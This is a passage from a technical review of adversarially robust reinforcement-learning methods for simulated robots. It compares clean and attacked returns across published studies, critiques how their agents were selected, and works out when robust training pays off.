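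The table shows the clean return and the lowest return under the three kinds of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL with SA penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
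| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| "WocaR-RL" | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| "WocaR-RL" with SA penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

A RaC method has the highest attacked return on every robot, but the loss in clean return varies greatly. On Walker2d, RaC-Radial's clean return is 9% lower than the SA penalty's, while its attacked return is more than eleven times as high. On Hopper, its clean return is 26% lower and its attacked return is 359 points higher. On HalfCheetah, RaC-SA has higher clean and attacked returns than the SA penalty.

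RaC-SA is a poor choice on Hopper. Its attacked returns there are very close to those of the SA penalty, as Andam and colleagues say, but its clean return is 36% lower. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial earns 300 points less than RADIAL under attack but 1,849 points more without an attack. Andam and colleagues list this as a loss because their table compares only attacked returns.

All eight methods learn from benign data, so the table does not compare training with and without adversarial data. It also has no plain PPO policy, so it does not show how much clean return each method gives up compared with ordinary training.

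The returns are interquartile means. Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes, dropped the best and worst quarters, and averaged the rest. This keeps a few unusual episodes from distorting the result, but it can also hide falls, because a walker that falls in a fifth of its episodes can have the same interquartile mean as one that never falls. RaC-Radial's return on Walker2d under Robust SARSA was 4,849 with a standard deviation of 2,002, so some of its episodes probably went very badly.

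### "WocaR-RL" without its penalty

The "WocaR-RL" that Andam and colleagues tested keeps the worst-case critic from the method Liang and colleagues published, but leaves out its weighted smoothness penalty. Its returns under attack were very poor, at −89 on HalfCheetah and 185 on Walker2d, but they may not reflect how the published method performs.

The version with the SA penalty is far more robust and closer to the published method, though it seems to lack the special weighting of states. Under attack, RaC-Mono scores 273 points more than this version on HalfCheetah, 6 more on Hopper and 2,841 fewer on Walker2d. Andam and colleagues report that RaC-Mono gains 4,759 points on HalfCheetah and 1,418 on Walker2d, but those gains are over the incomplete version.

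Liang and colleagues reported that, even without the penalty, their method did better than the ATLA methods on Hopper. Andam and colleagues also left out the penalty but tested against a much larger set of attackers, and their results suggest that the worst-case critic protects a policy very little without it.

### The best agent and the typical agent

Two runs of the same training algorithm can produce very different agents, so the results depend on which one a paper reports. Andam and colleagues began with the agents that had the highest clean returns in their search. They attacked these with 40 Robust SARSA attackers and discarded the agents that did badly. They then ran the full set of attacks on the rest, and the table shows the agent that did best.

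Li and colleagues trained 17 agents for each method and ranked them by their clean returns and returns under four attacks that need less compute. They then ran the two attacks that need more compute, SA-RL and PA-AD, on the median agent. Here is the lowest return under attack for each of three methods in both studies, with the median agent first and the best agent second. For WocaR-RL, the second figure is for the version with the SA penalty.

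| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 1,286 / 1,129 | 997 / 401 | 1,443 / 3,796 |
| RADIAL | 993 / 859 | 426 / 543 | 1,327 / 4,028 |
| WocaR-RL | 1,171 / 1,151 | 1,064 / 4,444 | 2,270 / 4,397 |

Testing against more attackers should find lower returns, as it did on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, however, the agents that faced 2,328 attackers kept about two to three times as much return as the median agents. The budgets were the same, and all the methods except RADIAL trained for the same number of steps. The higher returns are most likely due to picking the best agent instead of the median one, though the different averages may also contribute.

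An engineer who can train and attack many agents may reasonably care about the best one. But that agent's score is likely to be too high, because it comes from the same attacks used to select the agent. A fair test would attack the chosen agent again with new attackers. Comparing the best agents also favours RaC over the SA penalty, because RaC's larger search has more chances to produce a lucky agent.

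Starting with the highest clean returns may explain the odd result for the SA penalty on Walker2d. The chosen agent's clean return of 6,129 is far above the median agent's 4,875, but its attacked return is far below the median agent's. It presumably did well enough against the first 40 attackers, but the full set of Robust SARSA attackers reduced its return to 803, and SA-RL reduced it to 401. RaC-Radial's advantage might have looked smaller against another SA agent.

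### What published methods cost compared with PPO

Li and colleagues included plain PPO, so their results show how much clean return each method loses relative to it. The PPO and BARPO figures are repeated from the previous section for comparison.

| Robot | PPO | SA penalty | RADIAL | WocaR-RL | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | 3,629 / 1,171 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
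| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | 4,069 / 1,830 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO and the SA penalty each lower clean return by at most 7% relative to PPO on any robot, and both raise it on Hopper and Walker2d. RADIAL lowers it by 46% on Walker2d, and WocaR-RL lowers it by 24% on Ant. These larger losses bring no more robustness than the SA penalty, which keeps more clean return in both cases and has about the same or higher return under attack.

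These losses in clean return are small partly because the ordinary PPO agent was relatively weak and had less return to lose. With the SA penalty, the HalfCheetah agent lost only 5% of its clean return here, where the ordinary agent scored 5,048. It lost 49% in the 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues, where the ordinary agent scored 7,117, and 42% in the SAC experiments of Nakanishi and colleagues, where the ordinary agent scored 10,985. When training is short or the learning algorithm is inefficient, it is therefore easy to underestimate how much robust training reduces clean return.

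### The two kinds of training under the same attacks

All the policies in Li and colleagues' table appear to have been trained on benign data, so a direct comparison requires studies that tested policies trained with and without adversarial data against the same attacks. Four such studies appear in earlier sections.

The next table shows the returns of a policy trained on corrupted data minus those of one trained on benign data, so a positive number favours corrupted data. Each entry gives the difference in clean return first, then the difference in lowest attacked return.

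| Study and policies compared | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2021): ATLA with memory and penalty, SA-PPO | −414 / +696 | −645 / +331 | +2,525 / +1,778 | +1,067 / +1,254 |
| *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*: PA-ATLA, SA-PPO | −256 / +673 | −309 / +1,206 | +2,657 / +1,328 | +1,177 / +4,282 |
| Liu, Deng and colleagues: PA-ATLA, WocaR-RL (PA-AD only) | −167 / −58 | +22 / −474 | +257 / −429 | −127 / −178 |
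| Nakanishi and colleagues: VALT-SOFT, SAC with SA penalty | −9 / +39 | −236 / −199 | −469 / +1,558 | −71 / +2,689 |

Training on corrupted data gave a higher clean return in six of the sixteen comparisons and a lower one in ten, often by a small margin. This is weak evidence that attacking the agent during training lowers clean reward more than building robustness into the loss does. Under attack, training on corrupted data did better in eleven comparisons, but the studies share some policies, so the sixteen comparisons are not independent.

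The large advantages in the top half of the table don't come from the data alone, because ATLA also had a memory, the smoothness penalty and more training steps. The advantage under attack disappears against WocaR-RL, a stronger method that uses benign data. PA-ATLA lost to it even under the attack PA-ATLA had trained against. The four researchers who developed WocaR-RL had also developed PA-ATLA, so unfamiliarity with PA-ATLA probably doesn't explain the loss.

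In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests of PPO agents, training on benign data also gave the best results under attack on two robots. WocaR-RL did best on Walker2d, and the SA penalty with memory did best on Ant.

Only Nakanishi and colleagues' experiment with VALT-SOFT changed the data and nothing else, and its results differed by robot. Attacks throughout data collection reduced HalfCheetah's clean return by a third but did not reduce Ant's.

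Atari results also have to be read alongside the budget and the attack used. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found no loss of clean score in BankHeist with a budget of 1/255. Liang and colleagues used a budget of 3/255, and their WocaR-RL agent scored 1,220 without an attack, compared with 1,308 for an ordinary agent. An attack that searched for a harmful picture at each frame reduced the WocaR-RL agent's score only to 1,214, whereas PA-AD reduced it to 754. An agent can therefore look almost perfectly robust, even under the larger budget, if the attack is weak.

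### When robustness pays

None of these papers calculates how common attacks must be before a robust policy earns more on average. The following is simple arithmetic on their returns. Suppose that a full-strength attack affects a share $p$ of episodes and that only average return matters. A policy then earns

$$(1-p)\times\text{clean return}+p\times\text{attacked return}$$

The more robust policy earns more when

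$$p>\frac{\text{clean return lost}}{\text{clean return lost}+\text{attacked return gained}}$$

On Walker2d, changing from the SA penalty to RaC-Radial lowers clean return by 544 points and raises return under attack by 4,243. The change raises average return if attacks affect more than $544/(544 + 4{,}243)$ of episodes, or about 11%.

| Robot | Less robust policy | More robust policy | Clean lost | Attacked gained | Break-even $p$ |
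|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | SA penalty | RaC-Radial | 544 | 4,243 | 11% |
| Hopper | SA penalty | RaC-Radial | 938 | 359 | 72% |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-Radial | RaC-Mono | 568 | 942 | 38% |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | BARPO | 211 | 3,394 | 6% |
| Ant | PPO | BARPO | 357 | 5,932 | 6% |
| HalfCheetah | VALT-SOFT, no attacked data | VALT-SOFT, all attacked data | 2,983 | 2,039 | 59% |

Replacing an unprotected policy with a good robust one is worthwhile even when attacks are fairly rare, but replacing a robust policy with a still more robust one often isn't. For a Hopper policy already trained with the SA penalty, switching to RaC-Radial is worthwhile only if the policy is expected to be under attack most of the time.

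The break-even point also depends on which other policies are available. On Walker2d, the incomplete "WocaR-RL" has a clean return of 6,403, even higher than the SA penalty's, and it earns the most reward of the eight policies while $p$ is below about 15%. RaC-SA is best between 15% and 19%, and RaC-Radial is best only above 19%.

The formula requires ordinary averages, but Andam and colleagues report averages that leave out the best and worst quarters of episodes. On Walker2d, the SA-penalty policy's returns under SA-RL varied so much that its ordinary average is probably well above 401, while RaC-Radial's may be below 4,644. If the ordinary averages were 1,400 and 4,000, for example, the break-even point would rise from 11% to 17%.

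A full-strength attack also requires extensive access to the policy. In Andam and colleagues' tests, each SA-RL or PA-AD attacker trained for 2 million steps against the policy it was going to attack. That would take about 11 hours on a robot that acts 50 times a second, and the lowest return comes from the strongest of many such attackers. Few real opponents would have that much access unless they could copy the policy and attack it in a simulator.

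If the robot faces only random noise, ordinary training may be enough. In Li and colleagues' tests, PPO kept 88% of its clean return on HalfCheetah under noise within the same budget, and between 95% and 99% on the other three robots. On Ant, PPO earned 5,329 points under noise, compared with 4,979 for BARPO, so robust training would lose reward on that robot no matter how common the noise was.

Average return also leaves out damage. If every attacked run of the SA-penalty walker caused damage equivalent to losing another 2,000 points, and RaC-Radial prevented it, the break-even point on Walker2d would fall from 11% to 8%. On Hopper it might not move much, because both policies probably fall over under attack, given how little they earn. When a single accident is unacceptable, the engineer should set a separate limit on safety cost rather than include damage in the average.

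The share $p$ may depend on which policy the engineer chooses. An opponent who knows that false readings will bring down the robot has more reason to attack it, so a fragile policy may face more attacks than a robust one.
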